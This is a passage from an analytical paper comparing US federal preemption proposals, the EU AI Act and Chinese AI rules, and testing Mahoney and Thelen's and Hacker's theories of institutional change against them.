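| Proposal | What it would remove | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | State regulation of AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | State laws that courts strike down | Nothing by itself |
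| White House framework, March 2026 | State rules on developing models, and developers' liability for misuse by others | Whatever Congress passes, but no new regulator |
| House draft, June 2026 | State laws aimed at developing models, for three years | Duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

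The Senate removed the ten-year ban from the 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. President Trump's December 2025 order then told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. Because an order cannot repeal a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, which is harder while there is no federal AI statute.

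The June draft, written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), offered more. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little.

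*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reported on the more ambitious Senate draft. The draft's duty of care is the only addition in the table that might help a victim like the bakery, and only if victims could sue under it.

The House draft would most clearly preempt California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its effect on AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, is less clear because that law applies to users of AI as well as developers. Under the White House framework, if a firm gave an agent too many permissions without meaning any harm, the model's developer might still call that misuse by a third party and claim protection.

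The ten-year ban would not have been displacement, since nothing would have replaced the state laws. The House draft would have been, but only for rules on developing models, whereas most of the harm in the earlier examples came from how a company set up and used its agent. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won control of both houses in November, according to Caixin, so a new bill will probably need their support, and House Democrats rejected the June draft.

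### The EU's single statute as evidence

The EU already has a general AI statute, the AI Act. Its supporters can point to the summer of 2026, when the Act gave the Commission a legal basis to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins, while American officials had to adapt laws on nuisance and unfair competition. A single law is also easier to correct. The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable for the whole high-risk chapter about eight months after the Commission proposed the change.

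Critics can point to the same amendment, since the Act needed it before its main rules applied. Reopening a large statute also lets legislators negotiate more than the intended change. According to the University of Turku, the Council and Parliament restored some duties that the Commission wanted to simplify, and added a ban. The result was reasonably good, but a different majority could have weakened the Act.

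The EU did not replace its patchwork of older statutes either, and a country that copied the AI Act would still need most of its own older statutes to compensate people for harm.

### Testing the theory's predictions

Mahoney and Thelen's version of the theory and Hacker's both use veto power and discretion to predict how a rule will change. Rating a whole legal system on these two conditions is imprecise, because its statutes leave different amounts of discretion, but it allows a simple test.

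Legislation is easy to block in the United States, where a bill has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and in the EU, where Parliament and most member governments have to agree. It is hard to block in China, because no opposition party or court can stop a law that the leadership wants, even if ministries argue about it. US judges have wide discretion to decide what counts as unauthorised access, and Chinese regulators have wide discretion to fill in broadly worded rules. Discretion is narrower in the EU, at least under the AI Act, which sets fixed lists, dates and thresholds.

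| System | Veto power | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen predict | Hacker predicts | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Strong | Much | Drift | Conversion | Some of both |
| EU | Strong | Little | Layering | Drift | Layering |
| China | Weak | Much | Conversion | Open revision or repeal | Layering |

Both versions are half right about the United States. Under the hacking statute alone, Amazon has attempted conversion, and there has been some drift over break-ins that nobody intended. This is a weak test, because evidence of both modes partly supports both versions.

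Mahoney and Thelen's theory correctly predicts the main change in the EU, the AI Act. But that result depends on how much discretion EU law is rated as allowing. If the GDPR's broad principles counted for more than the AI Act's lists, discretion would be rated as wide and the theory would predict drift. Neither rating predicts the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive despite strong vetoes.

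Both versions of the theory are wrong about China. Changing the rating for veto power would not fix this, because neither version predicts layering where discretion is wide. The most likely explanation is that the theory assumes opponents who want to weaken or remove an old rule, and nobody in China seems to have been fighting the 2022 algorithm provisions. The internet regulator can also issue new measures with other agencies but can't rewrite the Civil Code, so adding a rule is easiest. But this explanation came after the result, and some conversion could be happening informally through the filing system, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

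California also doesn't fit the prediction. One party controls its government and its older laws leave judges a lot of room, which should favour conversion or open revision. The attorney general's nuisance suit against OpenAI attempts conversion, but most of the state's changes have added new layers to existing law.

The two versions also differ on where a single AI statute is most likely. Mahoney and Thelen expect displacement where vetoes are weak and discretion is narrow, and none of the three systems meets both conditions. Hacker's prediction of open revision or repeal points to China, where officials say they are speeding up a general AI law. Even there, the scholars' drafts would leave much of the old law in place. The Zhejiang draft would leave disputes over an agent's mistaken order to the Civil Code.
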